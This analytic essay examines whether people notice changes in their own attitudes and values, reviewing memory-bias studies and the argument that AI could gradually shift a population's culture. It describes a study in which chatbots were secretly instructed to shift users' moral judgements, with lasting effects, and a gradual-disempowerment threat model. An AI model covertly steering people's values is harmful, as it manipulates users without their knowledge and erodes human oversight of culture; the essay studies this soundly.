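# Misremembered past attitudes and whether people can see their own values change

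## What does it mean for a change of values to be invisible to those who undergo it?

People's attitudes and values change over their lives, and people do not always notice. Many remember their past views as closer to their current ones than they were, a tendency psychologists call consistency bias. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) ask what would happen if AI systems slowly shifted the values of a whole population, and whether anyone in it could tell.

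Suppose a survey interviewer asks a man how far he favours legalising marijuana, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (completely), and he answers 3. Two years later he answers the same question with a 6. Asked what he thought two years earlier, he sincerely says that his answer has always been 6. He is unaware that his view has changed, and the only evidence of the change is his first answer, in a survey archive he will never read.

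### Attitudes, values and drift

The man reported an attitude, which is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a particular thing. The usual definition in psychology, from Eagly and Chaiken's *The Psychology of Attitudes* (1993), distinguishes the attitude, an inner tendency, from the ratings and remarks that express it. So the man's answers of 3 and 6 could differ even if his attitude stayed the same, perhaps because he was in a bad mood the first time.

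A value is a broad standard of what matters, such as fairness or loyalty, and it guides many attitudes. The psychologist Schwartz (2022) describes values as applying across situations and says that each person ranks them by importance. According to Schwartz, people are rarely aware of their values when making everyday decisions, and become conscious of them when an action would serve one value but conflict with another. If that is right, a change of value could go unnoticed for longer than a change of attitude, because people have few occasions in daily life to examine their values.

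The European Social Survey (2023) notes that researchers distinguish little between values and attitudes, and usually measure values with sets of attitude questions about religion, morality, politics or work. Evidence about changing values is therefore often evidence about changing attitudes, from which the change in values is inferred.

Value drift is a gradual change, for better or worse, in what people value that they did not choose. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, uses the term more loosely for any change in the values of an individual or a community, and says drift can be desirable, since people may grow wiser. LessWrong's *Value drift* entry adds that the change often takes a direction nobody originally intended.

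Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) give a fuller definition of drift in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, which is about people who talk with chatbots over long periods. They define it as a gradual, often unnoticed shift towards a state that a person would not typically reach alone. Whether the shift often goes unnoticed is the factual question in dispute here, so the definition is better without "often unnoticed".

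### Catching a change without relying on memory

A panel study puts the same questions to the same people at two or more dates, while a repeated cross-section puts them to a new sample of the population each time. The US National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, a panel, recruited almost 9,000 people in 1997 and had interviewed them 19 times by 2020. Datta, O'Muircheartaigh and Scherpf (2020), in *Longitudinal Surveys*, explain that a panel can show gross change, meaning everyone who changed their answer, while a repeated cross-section can show only the net result. If a thousand people come to support legal marijuana while a thousand others turn against it, a panel records two thousand changes of mind that a repeated cross-section misses because they cancel out.

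Datta and colleagues also explain that surveys should ask for opinions in the present tense, because a question such as what one thought of the president's performance on 1 March is hard to answer. Only a panel survey could reveal the difference between the man's 3 and his 6, because it keeps his earlier answer.

Marijuana is a good example for another reason. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, point out that about 35% of American adults supported legalisation in 2006 and nearly 60% did less than ten years later, according to the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll. People may have changed their minds. Or older people who disapproved may have died while younger people who approved came of age, a process called cohort replacement. Even where individuals did change, the average conceals how. Keskintürk and colleagues break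 it into three parts:

average change = share of people who changed × average size of their change × net direction

The net direction is the share of changers who moved up minus the share who moved down, so it doesn't show how far each person moved. The change in the average doesn't show this either. If the average on a nine-point scale rises by one point, everyone could have moved up by one, a quarter of people could have moved up by four while the rest stayed the same, or half could have moved up by four and a quarter down by four. The difference affects whether people notice their own change, because a shift of one point is easy to miss and a shift of four ought to be harder to miss.

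Every answer in a panel survey contains some error, so a difference between a person's answers may not mean that their views changed. In simulations, Keskintürk and colleagues found that panel data can narrow down how many people changed and by how much, but can reliably identify which people changed only under very narrow conditions. This calls for caution in any study that compares one person's memory with one old answer.

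It is also unclear how much adults' values change. Kiley and Vaisey, in *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared a model in which people keep updating their views with one in which their dispositions settle early in life, using 183 questions from General Social Survey panels between 2006 and 2014. The results were complex but fitted the settled-dispositions model somewhat better. To the extent that dispositions do settle early, a population's values can change even though hardly any of its members' values have, and each member who reports no change is then right.

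### Four ways to miss a change

The man who says his answer has always been 6 has failed to notice that he changed. But if he sees his old questionnaire, he may remember at once that a friend's illness changed his mind, and he may have a firm view on whether the change was for the better. A population is in the same position if its members have forgotten that legalisation was ever a minority view but could explain and judge the shift if they saw the old polls.

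A person may also notice that his view has changed but misjudge how far or in which direction. He may remember that he used to support an idea less, but put his old answer at 5 when it was 3. He might even believe that he used to support it more, at 8. A whole country could know that support had risen and still believe that it started at 50% rather than 35%.

A man who remembers the 3 correctly can still be wrong about why he changed, crediting a documentary when the shift came from weeks of conversation with a chatbot. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues likewise distinguish between users who may not realise that a change is happening and users who may not understand what is causing it. Their account also suggests how the cause could go unnoticed across a population. One member of a family becomes surer of political claims after long use of a chatbot, and the household's standards for checking such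 claims slip. Relatives who never use the chatbot then drift too, and have no reason to suspect it. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues offer this as a conjecture to guide research and did not observe such a family.

Finally, he may see the change accurately, know its cause, and not count it as a loss. Whether this is a failure at all depends on whether he lost anything worth keeping. Many people would say he learned something when he changed his mind about marijuana. But if he had stopped caring about being honest with his friends, they would say he had lost something. The EA Forum entry describes an imagined meeting with a future self at the opposite end of the political spectrum. Some people would recoil and want to stop the change, though the future self is presumably content with it. A society can likewise have excellent trend data, understand the causes, and celebrate a change that its members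 fifty years earlier would have mourned.

Records and experiments can show whether people noticed a change in their values, how well they judged its size, and what caused it, but not that the change was a loss. Calling it a loss requires a standard of value, and the standard people have available is the set of values that changed.

### The argument about AI and culture

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could gradually lose its influence over the economy, the state and culture, even without a sudden leap in what AI can do. They expect these losses to reinforce one another, because economic power shapes cultural narratives and political decisions, and cultural shifts change economic and political behaviour.

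Culture here means the beliefs, practices, values and works people pass on to one another. Unlike the economy and the state, culture shapes the preferences by which people judge it, which affects whether they notice it changing. A worker with no wages can judge the loss by wants that the economy did not wholly create, but someone whose culture has changed judges the new culture by tastes and principles that came partly from it.

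Culture still stayed roughly in line with human interests, because beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities or lose their followers. *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, a later essay by one of the paper's authors, takes its title from a drastic case. In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle because of a prophecy. A famine followed, and hardly anyone holds the belief today. The commentary *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* explains in economic terms that cultures had to keep people productive, and thus alive, and that this constraint lapses once AI makes human labour unnecessary. Its author thinks this is a great point, but still worries much less about such paths than about AI systems that seek power outright.

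In *Memetic Capture*, a workshop paper from June, Sahoo (2026) argues that cultural disempowerment is "self-concealing", whereas people notice when they cannot find work or when their votes stop counting. Sahoo lists three routes to it: AI systems make more of the stories, images and music that people consume, decide more of what reaches each person, and replace other people in conversations about what to believe. Because culture forms what people want, they would experience such a shift as a change in their own wants and might never feel a loss. Sahoo calls this the "reflexivity problem" and concludes from it that public comment, consumer boycotts and elections are not enough to protect a culture, since each depends on people recognising that something is wrong.

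Step by step, the combined argument runs as follows.

1. Culture shapes people's values, including the values by which they judge culture.
2. In the past, cultures that badly harmed their own members tended to fail, and this feedback kept culture roughly in line with human interests.
3. As AI systems take over more of the making, selecting and discussing of culture, and as economies need people less, the feedback weakens.
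4. Culture, and people's values with it, could therefore drift away from human interests.
5. People do not reliably perceive a gradual change in their own values, its size or its cause.
6. People who do perceive such a change judge it by the values they now hold, and so do not count it as a loss.
7. People resist a change only if they perceive it and count it as a loss.

Conclusion: the drift could continue without provoking resistance, and safeguards that wait for people to object would fail.

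Steps 1 to 4 restate Kulveit and colleagues, and the rest spells out what Sahoo's claim requires. Sahoo's wording sometimes fits step 5 and sometimes step 6. The reflexivity problem concerns people not feeling a loss. Elsewhere, Sahoo defines "memetic capture" partly by the condition that "humans can no longer recognise the displacement as such", which could mean that they miss the change or that they miss AI's part in it. For the claim of self-concealment, *Memetic Capture* cites an earlier paper, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026). That paper predicts that societies will "lose capacity to perceive value erosion while it occurs", which means they will fail to notice the change. It supports its wider case with a simulation of institutions and reports no observations of people.

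The distinction matters because, for any one person, either step 5 or step 6 is enough to prevent resistance. Someone who never notices the change has no reason to mourn it (step 5), and someone who welcomes it will not resist even if they see it clearly (step 6). Evidence that people remember their old attitudes well would therefore weaken step 5 but not step 6.

### Which steps psychologists can test

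Steps 5, 6 and 7 are psychological. To test step 5, researchers can ask people about their attitudes, then ask again later and have them recall their first answers. The difference between the recalled and original answers measures how aware people are of the change. To test step 6, researchers can show people their earlier answers and ask whether the change was a gain or a loss. Step 7 is the prediction that people who miss the change, or who see it but don't count it as a loss, will not oppose it. Sociologists can object that a population's values also change as younger cohorts replace older ones, which no test of individual memory would detect.

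Steps 2 and 4 are questions for history and social science, and step 4 also requires a view of what human interests are. Step 3 is mostly a forecast about institutions, but it assumes that talking with an AI system can change a person's values, which researchers can test in a laboratory.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral the acts in various scenarios were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

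| Scenarios | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The persuasive chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when researchers repeat a question. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this tendency as the explanation. The sample is small, but the ratings had not returned to their starting point after two weeks.

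The study is much weaker on awareness. Participants rated how likeable and how convincing they found each chatbot. The two chatbots scored about the same, so Teng and colleagues concluded that participants were not aware of the influence. But a person could know that a chatbot had talked them into leniency and still rate the neutral one just as convincing. The chatbot ratings indicate at most whether participants noticed what was influencing them. To learn whether participants knew their views had changed, the researchers could have asked them at the second visit what rating they gave at the start.

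## Do people remember their earlier attitudes as closer to their present ones?

Since at least the early 1970s, psychologists and political scientists have asked people to recall, weeks or years later, how they had answered questions about their attitudes. On average, the remembered answer falls between the old answer and the new one, and it is often closer to the new one.

This is consistency bias. For anyone whose view has changed, a simple fraction gives its size:

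displacement = (remembered answer − first answer) ÷ (current answer − first answer)

The man who moved from 3 to 6 on legal marijuana has a displacement of 0 if he remembers a 3, and of 1 if he remembers a 6. If he remembers a 5, his displacement is two thirds. In that case he knows he changed, and in which direction, but thinks he moved one point instead of three.

### Changing people's minds and asking what they used to think

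In the classic experiment, by Goethals and Reckman (1973), high-school pupils gave their opinions on several social issues, including busing children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to achieve racial integration. According to Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, the pupils then met in small groups with others who shared their view, and one member of each group, who was working for the experimenters, argued strongly for the opposite side. The pupils tended to shift towards that member's position. When they tried to recall their original opinions, their answers were closer to their new views than to what they had first said.

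The psychologist Jeremy Dean, in *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, adds that pupils who had at first favoured busing remembered having opposed it, while those who had at first opposed it remembered being much more favourable than they were. The pupils said the discussion had not significantly changed their views and had, if anything, confirmed them. They were therefore unaware both that their views had changed and of what had changed them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, also distinguish these two kinds of ignorance.

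A control group of pupils who took no part in the discussions recalled their first answers correctly. Dean concludes that the errors had nothing to do with forgetting, but this result doesn't show that. Nobody had tried to change the control pupils' minds, so a control pupil who had forgotten the first answer and gave a current opinion instead would usually still have been right. The control group does show that pupils make few errors on the recall question when their views stay the same, but the control pupils may have remembered their first answers no better than the others did.

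Wolfe and Williams used a written text instead of a discussion, and studied a belief (a judgement about whether something is true) rather than an attitude. Students at a university in the American Midwest rated the claim that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, from 1 (completely disbelieve) to 9 (completely believe). The researchers invited only those with firm views (1 to 3 or 7 to 9) to the next stage. Seven to eleven weeks later, 128 of them read nearly 1,900 words of one-sided argument about the research on spanking. Half read a text that agreed with their view, and half read one that contradicted it.

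The students then rated the claim again on a sheet of paper. The experimenter took the sheet away and asked them to circle the number they had chosen at the beginning of the semester. In a second experiment, with 117 students and a gap of six to ten weeks, participants read the text on paper and could take notes.

In the averages below, Wolfe and Williams reversed the scale for students who believed in spanking, so a low number always means a firm view and 5 means unsure.

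| Experiment and text | First answer | After reading | Remembered first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, text agreed with reader | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| First, text contradicted reader | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Second, text agreed with reader | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |
| Second, text contradicted reader | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |

In both experiments, students who read the contradicting text changed their attitudes by about 1.75 points on average but remembered a change of only 0.44 points. Their displacement was 0.75.

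Some of this probably comes from inviting only students with extreme first answers, since such answers tend to drift towards the middle whatever people read. Students who read a text that agreed with them also drifted towards the middle, although nothing in the text argued for it. Subtracting their drift from the other students' figures reduces the displacement to 0.68 in the first experiment and 0.62 in the second, so those students still failed to remember well over half of the change.

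Understanding the text better did not help students remember their old beliefs. Wolfe and Williams tested how well students recognised sentences from the text, and had them answer questions about it or list its evidence, but none of these scores predicted how accurately they remembered what they had believed before.

Hessler, Simon and colleagues (2014), in *Belief Change and Memory for Previous Beliefs*, tested whether stating a new opinion first makes people remember their old one as closer to it. They asked 166 students about the claim that television violence causes real violence, and had all of them read a text that contradicted their view. Students who recalled their old rating before giving a new one remembered it no better than students who did the reverse. In a third group, the experimenters read students their old rating aloud before asking for the current one, and these students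 changed their belief less. Reminding people of an old opinion may therefore affect their current one, which complicates using such reminders only to inform people that they have changed.

### Voters and their past opinions

The students changed their minds about spanking in a single session, and the topic mattered little to most of them. Wolfe and Williams chose it partly because few of the students had children. Panel studies instead track how people's views on issues they vote about change in ordinary life.

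Markus (1986) used a panel of American parents and their children. In 1973 and 1982, participants gave their positions on matters such as welfare spending, equality for women and political ideology, and in 1982 they also recalled their 1973 positions. *Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?* (Lowenthal and Loewenstein, 2001) reports that the positions were fairly stable, but that people remembered them as more stable than they were.

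Parents believed their views had changed more than the children believed theirs had, although the two generations did not differ significantly in how much they changed. Lowenthal and Loewenstein connect this with the popular idea that people grow more conservative with age. Parents who accept that idea may remember being more progressive when young than they were. Memory can therefore exaggerate change as well as hide it, at least when people expect to have changed.

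A similar bias appeared over a much shorter interval. *From Primary to Presidency* followed 602 Americans through the 2016 presidential election. They were surveyed in May, when the parties were still choosing their candidates, then just before the vote, and again in January. The second survey drew 414 of the original participants and the third drew 329. Each time, people rated Donald Trump, Ted Cruz, Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders from 0 (completely unfavourable) to 100 (completely favourable). In the later surveys, they also tried to recall their ratings from the previous survey.

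The researchers then estimated how far a remembered rating depended on the original one and how far on the current one. With each rating in standard units, and allowing for party, the result for the first interval was roughly:

remembered May rating = 0.37 × actual May rating + 0.58 × current rating

Among people who gave Clinton the same rating in May, those who liked her more in November also tended to remember having liked her more in May. People's November ratings predicted their memories better than their actual May ratings did. But people gave the November and remembered ratings in the same sitting, in the same mood and after the same news, which gave the November ratings an advantage that has little to do with memory.

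Democrats who had wanted a different candidate, for example, raised their average rating of Clinton from 42 in May to 51 in the autumn, but remembered their May rating as 47 on average. This displacement of 0.57 was somewhat smaller than that among the students who read about spanking.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, and people who were surer of their memory relied more on their current view. In January, the researchers explained the bias to participants and asked whether it might have affected them. Only 24% of the 326 who answered accepted that it might have, even though the researchers counted "I have no idea" as accepting it. The rest denied it or wrote about something else. Some who said they felt the same as before had moved by more than 30 points on Trump or Clinton.

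People can misremember even which party they belonged to, though one might expect that to be easier to remember than a number between 0 and 100. Niemi, Katz and Newman (1979), in *Reconstructing Past Partisanship*, compared what nearly 1,300 Americans called themselves in 1972 with what they recalled in 1976. Among those who were clearly Democrats, Republicans or independents in 1976, 22.4% had been in a different one of these groups in 1972, but only 3.6% recalled changing.

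The interviewers asked whether people had ever thought of themselves differently, and if so when, rather than asking them to repeat their 1972 answer. A lifelong Democrat who called himself an independent during one bad year might reasonably leave that out. Leaving out a switch from one party to the other is harder to excuse. In the tables of Niemi and colleagues, 36 people had made that switch, and no more than ten recalled it.

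Niemi and colleagues also compared the histories that the same people gave in 1972, 1974 and 1976. More than half contradicted themselves, often about the year or details of a change. A quarter of the sample contradicted themselves on whether they had ever changed.

### Asking people whether they have changed

People might be bad at remembering an old rating and still know that they had changed their minds, so some researchers have asked about the change itself. Lowenthal and Loewenstein did this with 163 registered voters in Pennsylvania, whom interviewers telephoned in August and October 1996, during Bill Clinton's re-election campaign against Bob Dole. Voters rated their support for welfare reform, the importance of the environment as an issue, and their approval of each candidate on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a move of ten points or more as a change.

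By that standard, roughly half the voters changed on each topic, but between about three quarters and nine tenths, depending on the topic, said they had not. The published figures also allow a more informative check of whether the voters who reported a change were the ones who had changed.

| Topic | Reported a change, among those who had changed | Reported a change, among those who had not |
|---|---|---|
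| Welfare reform | 17% | 20% |
| Environment | 15% | 11% |
| Clinton | 27% | 22% |
| Dole | 25% | 29% |

If voters had known whether they had changed, the figures in the first column would be much higher than those in the second. The two columns are nearly the same, and on welfare reform and Dole the voters who had not changed were slightly more likely to report a change. None of the differences was statistically significant. Lowenthal and Loewenstein acknowledge that some ten-point moves may be noise in how people use a long scale, but more than a quarter of the ratings moved by at least 20 points.

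In August, the interviewers had also asked people how likely they were to change their ratings by October. Most expected no change, but fewer kept the same ratings than had expected to. Still, on some topics, including the environment, people who predicted a change were more likely to change. The researchers could therefore learn a little about change from people's forecasts, but almost nothing from their memories.

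People may not notice a change of mind during an election campaign, since their opinions can shift while they are busy with other things. Two citizen deliberations in Finland offered better conditions for noticing. In 2006, 135 people spent a day discussing whether the country should build another nuclear power plant, and in 2012, 207 people spent two days discussing immigration. Trained moderators led small groups under rules of respectful discussion, and participants received information packs. Because the purpose was to reconsider one's opinions, researchers expected people to notice if they had revised theirs.

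Before and after the discussions, participants answered 8 questions on nuclear power or 14 on immigration. When asked whether they agreed that their position had changed, 78% disagreed in the first deliberation and 72% in the second.

The researchers compared these reports with the recorded answers. Whether people had become more favourable or unfavourable overall had no clear link with reported change on nuclear power and only a weak one on immigration. The researchers also counted the questions on which each person had switched sides. In the nuclear deliberation, people who said their position had changed had switched on 2.75 questions on average, against 1.81 for the others. On immigration, the averages were 3.08 and 1.86. Participants therefore had some sense of having switched sides, but the correlation between switching and reported change was only about 0.2 in each deliberation, where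 1 would be perfect agreement.

By contrast, people who became more extreme were especially likely to say that they had stayed the same. The researchers counted the questions on which each person ended up further out on the side they already favoured. On nuclear power, the average was 3.18 questions for people who said that their position had not changed and 1.76 for those who said it had. On immigration, the averages were 4.38 and 3.15.

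The researchers took this as a sign that people become polarised without realising it. At least part of the result has two simpler explanations. Nobody can both switch sides on a question and become more extreme on their original side, so people who switched on more questions had fewer on which they could become more extreme. If switching sides makes people say that they changed, those who more often became more extreme will be more likely to deny it. The wording may also matter, because a woman who was mildly against nuclear power and is now firmly against it may take "my position changed" to mean that she switched sides, and so disagree without being mistaken about herself.

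Older experiments on polarisation found nearly the reverse of the result in Finland, where people became more extreme and denied it. Participants read arguments on both sides of a controversial issue and said afterwards that their views had become more extreme. But Wolfe and Williams point out that when researchers compared ratings from before and after the reading, they generally did not find this polarisation. Asking people how they have changed is therefore a poor substitute for asking them the original question twice.

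### Which changes people notice

People probably notice a switch between support and opposition more easily than a change in the strength of their support, because a switch changes how they would describe their view. Someone who now supports nuclear power may remember signing a petition against it, or arguing about it with a brother. Someone who moved from 7 to 9 on the scale would have called themselves a supporter at both points, so they would have no similar memory of the change. This may partly explain the poor results in Pennsylvania. About half the voters changed on each topic, but only 3% crossed the midpoint of the scale on Clinton and 12% on the environment, so most of the changes were of the kind that is harder to notice.

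In the 2016 election, Democrats who had preferred another candidate to Clinton in May later remembered rating her more warmly than they had. But when asked in the autumn whom they had supported in May, 91% of them correctly recalled that it was not Clinton, even though she was by then their party's nominee. People seem to remember which candidate they preferred more easily than how much they liked one. Republicans were less accurate, as a quarter of those who had preferred someone other than Trump remembered having preferred him.

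People may not notice even when they switch sides. The pupils who went from supporting busing to opposing it remembered having always opposed it. Most of the Americans who changed parties also seem to have remembered always belonging to their new party.

In Wolfe and Williams's experiments, people who changed more made larger errors about what they used to think. In Finland, people were somewhat more likely to realise that they had changed when the change was drastic. These findings could both hold if, for example, displacement were always 0.75, so that people remembered only a quarter of any change. A person who moves one point on a nine-point scale would then remember moving a quarter of a point, which rounds to no change. A person who moves six points would remember moving one and a half. The second person's error is much larger, but only the second person notices a change. On this account,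 people miss small changes and underestimate large ones.

Strong attitudes should be easier to remember, and Dean suggests that the busing experiment would have worked less well with long-held, deeply felt views. There is little evidence for this. People had strong opinions of Clinton and Trump in 2016, yet the bias appeared there too. Niemi and colleagues found large errors even among people who were very interested in politics. In Pennsylvania, voters who began with extreme ratings were the least likely to change, but how often voters reported a change did not depend on their initial ratings. Strength may therefore do more to keep an attitude from changing than to help people remember it once it has changed.

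The length of the delay seems to matter little, although none of these studies was designed to vary only the delay. The 2016 election study comes closest. Its first two surveys were about five and a half months apart, and its last two about two and a half. The weights on the original and current ratings were 0.37 and 0.58 over the longer interval and 0.38 and 0.59 over the shorter one. If people were gradually losing an initially accurate memory, the original rating should have had more weight after the shorter interval.

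### From opinions to values

These studies concern candidates, parties, policies and a few factual claims. None of the researchers asked people to recall their values, such as how much weight they once gave to loyalty or fairness. Party identification comes closest to a value, because political scientists have often treated it as a lasting disposition that shapes many opinions. But Niemi and colleagues found that people remembered their past party identification badly enough to raise doubts about whether it is such a disposition.

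Adults may have few lasting value changes to misremember. According to *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, most of the change in the General Social Survey panels looks like temporary attitude shifts or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people. It was also somewhat more common for public behaviour and prominent issues than for private attitudes.

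When values do change, though, people may find it harder to notice than a change of opinion. Someone can be for or against busing, but almost everyone is in favour of honesty, loyalty and fairness. A person whose values change will usually still approve of all three but care less about one of them than before. The Finnish participants were least likely to report this kind of shift, in which a person stays on the same side. A change in the order of someone's values might be easier to notice. A man who once lied to protect a friend and would now refuse could remember the lie and realise that he now puts honesty above loyalty.

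## Why does memory of an attitude move towards the present?

Few people store their opinions as numbers on a scale, so someone who has to recall a rating from years ago must work it out. The psychologist Michael Ross (1989) proposed that people do this in two steps. They start from what they think now, then adjust their answer if they think they are likely to have changed.

The second step depends on what Ross called implicit theories, which are everyday beliefs, seldom put into words, about which traits and opinions last and what makes them change. According to *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, people with a theory of stability exaggerate how similar the past was to the present, and people who believe that change should have happened exaggerate the difference. Most people have no reason to think that their view of welfare or nuclear power has changed,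 so they adjust little or not at all. On this account, consistency bias comes from assuming that attitudes are stable, which is usually reasonable but sometimes wrong.

Rearranging the fraction for displacement, here called w, gives a formula for what a person recalls:

recalled attitude = past attitude + w × (current attitude − past attitude)

If w is 0.7, the man who moved from 3 to 6 on legal marijuana recalls his earlier attitude as 3 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1. He changed by 3 points but remembers a change of 0.9.

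Ross's account explains why w could differ between two people whose views changed in the same way. If the man assumes that he has always held his view, he will recall a 6, and w is 1. If he believes that people like him have warmed to legalisation by about two points, he will recall a 4, and w is one third. If he thinks of himself as a convert who used to oppose legalisation outright, he might recall a 1 and feel that he moved five points, and w is negative. If he recalls an 8, w is above 1 and he is wrong about which way his view moved.

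### When people expect to have changed

Conway and Ross (1984) tested whether people who expect to change exaggerate how much they have changed. They assigned some students to a study-skills course and put others on a waiting list. Both groups rated their skills at the start and later tried to remember those ratings. Students who took the course remembered their ratings as lower than they had been, while those on the waiting list showed no such bias. Since the same amount of time had passed for both groups, ordinary forgetting does not explain the difference.

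But the students may have had a better reason for marking themselves down. Someone who has just learned what good note-taking involves may realise that their old rating was too generous. Researchers call this a response shift, a change in what a question or a point on the scale means to the person answering. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term to a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues. People in that study rated themselves as more dogmatic after a programme meant to make them less so, yet said in interviews that the programme was beneficial. Howard and colleagues suspected that the participants now had a stricter idea of dogmatism. They recommended asking people after a programme to rate what they had been like before it as well as what they were like now, so that both ratings would use the same standard.

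That remedy assumes that people remember their earlier state accurately and judge it by the same standard as their present one. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* examined how patients arrived at their answers about their health and found that neither assumption held. When patients looked back, they often described a different initial state from the one they had described at the time, or had a different period in mind. A lower rating in hindsight can therefore come partly from a new standard and partly from faulty memory, and Conway and Ross's result does not separate the two.

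Expectations can also alter people's memories of things that don't involve them. Spiro (1980) had people read a story about Bob, who wants to marry Margie but does not want children. In one version, Margie desperately wants children and is horrified. Some readers of this version then learned that the couple had married, and when they later recalled the story, they added incidents that helped to explain the marriage. They had nothing to gain from these additions, which seem to have come from their general knowledge of relationships.

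Ross's account is weak in that it can explain too much. One can suppose that a person who remembers too little change holds a theory of stability, and that a person who remembers too much holds a theory of change. *Implicit Theories and Context in Personal Recollection*, a study of how Romanians recalled their political and economic past, points out that Ross accepted that people apply these theories only under certain conditions but did not explore which ones. Experiments like Conway and Ross's are more convincing because the researchers created the expectation themselves.

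### Do people want to have been consistent?

In Ross's first step, people start from a number already in their heads and do not move far enough from it, which psychologists call anchoring. Alternatively, people may misremember because they want to, perhaps because inconsistency is uncomfortable, as dissonance theory holds, or because they would like to have been right. If so, people with more at stake should distort their memories more, in whichever direction suits them, and rewarding accuracy should reduce the distortion.

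Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues tested these predictions in four studies with 10,776 people in 11 countries (*Historical Narratives about the COVID-19 Pandemic are Motivationally Biased*, 2023). In the first study, 1,644 German adults tried in late 2022 to recall how they had answered questions during 2020 or the following winter about topics such as the risk of infection, mask wearing and trust in the government. They also said how strongly they identified with being vaccinated or unvaccinated, for instance whether they were proud of it.

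On average, vaccinated people had rated their chance of infection at 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but remembered rating it at 4.30. The more they identified with being vaccinated, the higher the risk they remembered. Among unvaccinated people, stronger identification went with a lower remembered risk.

A wish to justify one's own choice would produce this pattern, since remembering the danger as grave makes vaccination look wise, and remembering it as slight makes vaccination look unnecessary. But people's different theories of how they changed could also produce it. A vaccinated woman may believe that the vaccines made the pandemic less frightening, and infer that she was more frightened before they arrived. An unvaccinated man may see himself as someone who was never afraid.

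The second study offered a more direct test by rewarding accuracy. In it, 3,105 people in Germany and Austria recalled their answers from December 2021. The researchers told one group that accurate answers would earn them more entries in a raffle for 100 euros, told another group about errors in other people's memories, and gave a control group neither treatment. Neither treatment significantly improved recall, but the results were too imprecise to show that the effects were negligible.

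However, the information about memory errors was an odd warning, because each participant saw a random figure, between 10% and 90%, for the share of people who had underestimated their past answers. Some participants were therefore told that such errors were rare.

The third study offered much more money. Half of 906 vaccinated Germans could each win 25 euros, with better chances the closer their recalled answer was to the original. In the researchers' statistical model, people without the offer overestimated their past rating of the infection risk by 1.60 points, and the offer reduced this error by 0.38. Across six questions about the pandemic, the offer also made people's recalled answers depend slightly more on their original ones. People evidently still had some information about their old views and used more of it when they had a reason to.

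Sprengholz and colleagues take the effect of payment as evidence of motive, because payment did not significantly improve people's memory of something neutral, the time of day at which they had completed the earlier survey. But payment raised the weight of the true answer by similar amounts, 0.08 for the pandemic questions and 0.09 for the time of day. The second estimate was not significant because it came from a single question and was less precise. Payment may simply make people try harder to remember, whatever the subject.

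The neutral question, which asked what time of day people had answered the earlier survey, is more informative about anchoring because people have no stake in the answer. The time they remembered depended at least as much on when they were answering the current survey (a weight of 0.22) as on the true time (0.18). Inferring the past time from the present one may even be sensible, since someone who answers surveys in the evening now probably did so two years ago.

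Memory can therefore move towards the present even when people have no motive to misremember. A motive may add to this shift where people's identity is involved, but the pandemic studies cannot separate its effect from that of the theories of change that come with an identity.

The count reaches 11 countries because of the fourth study, in which 5,121 people in ten countries estimated how others, rather than they themselves, had felt at the start of the pandemic. The researchers compared these estimates with a survey from March and April 2020. In all ten countries, most participants overestimated how many people had thought infection likely, and in eight, most underestimated how many had expected the illness to be severe. The evidence on how people remember their own views comes only from Germany and Austria.

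### Noise that looks like bias

Many of these studies measure bias with a regression, which calculates how much weight to give the old answer and the current answer when predicting the recalled one. The current answer would have considerable weight even if memory were perfect, yet researchers often treat a large weight as a sign that the present has distorted memory.

Suppose that nobody's attitude has changed and that everyone remembers it correctly. Their answers still contain noise, because people hesitate between a 5 and a 6 or answer carelessly:

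first answer = attitude + noise

current answer = attitude + different noise

recalled answer = attitude + different noise again

The reliability of an answer is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between people. Suppose it is 0.7 for all three. If the noise in each answer is independent of the rest, any two answers have only the attitude in common, so they correlate at 0.7. Call the weight on the first answer a and the weight on the current answer b. With every answer in standard units, the best-predicting weights satisfy two equations:

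a + 0.7b = 0.7

0.7a + b = 0.7

The equations are symmetrical, so a and b are equal. Replacing b with a gives 1.7a = 0.7, so each weight is 0.7 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.41. The current answer has this weight because it is a second imperfect measurement of the attitude that people are correctly remembering. A researcher who treated the weight as a measure of bias would therefore find a lot of bias in people who remember perfectly.

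In this example the weights are equal, whereas in the study of the 2016 American election they were 0.37 for the original rating and 0.58 for the current one. A mood that affects both the current and the recalled rating can produce unequal weights without any memory bias. If the reliability were 0.88 and about a fifth of the noise in the current rating carried over into the recalled one, the weights would be within about 0.01 of the study's, even if nobody's attitude had changed and memory were unbiased. Some people's attitudes clearly did change during that campaign, so this cannot be the full explanation, but the weights alone do not show how much of the pattern is due to memory.

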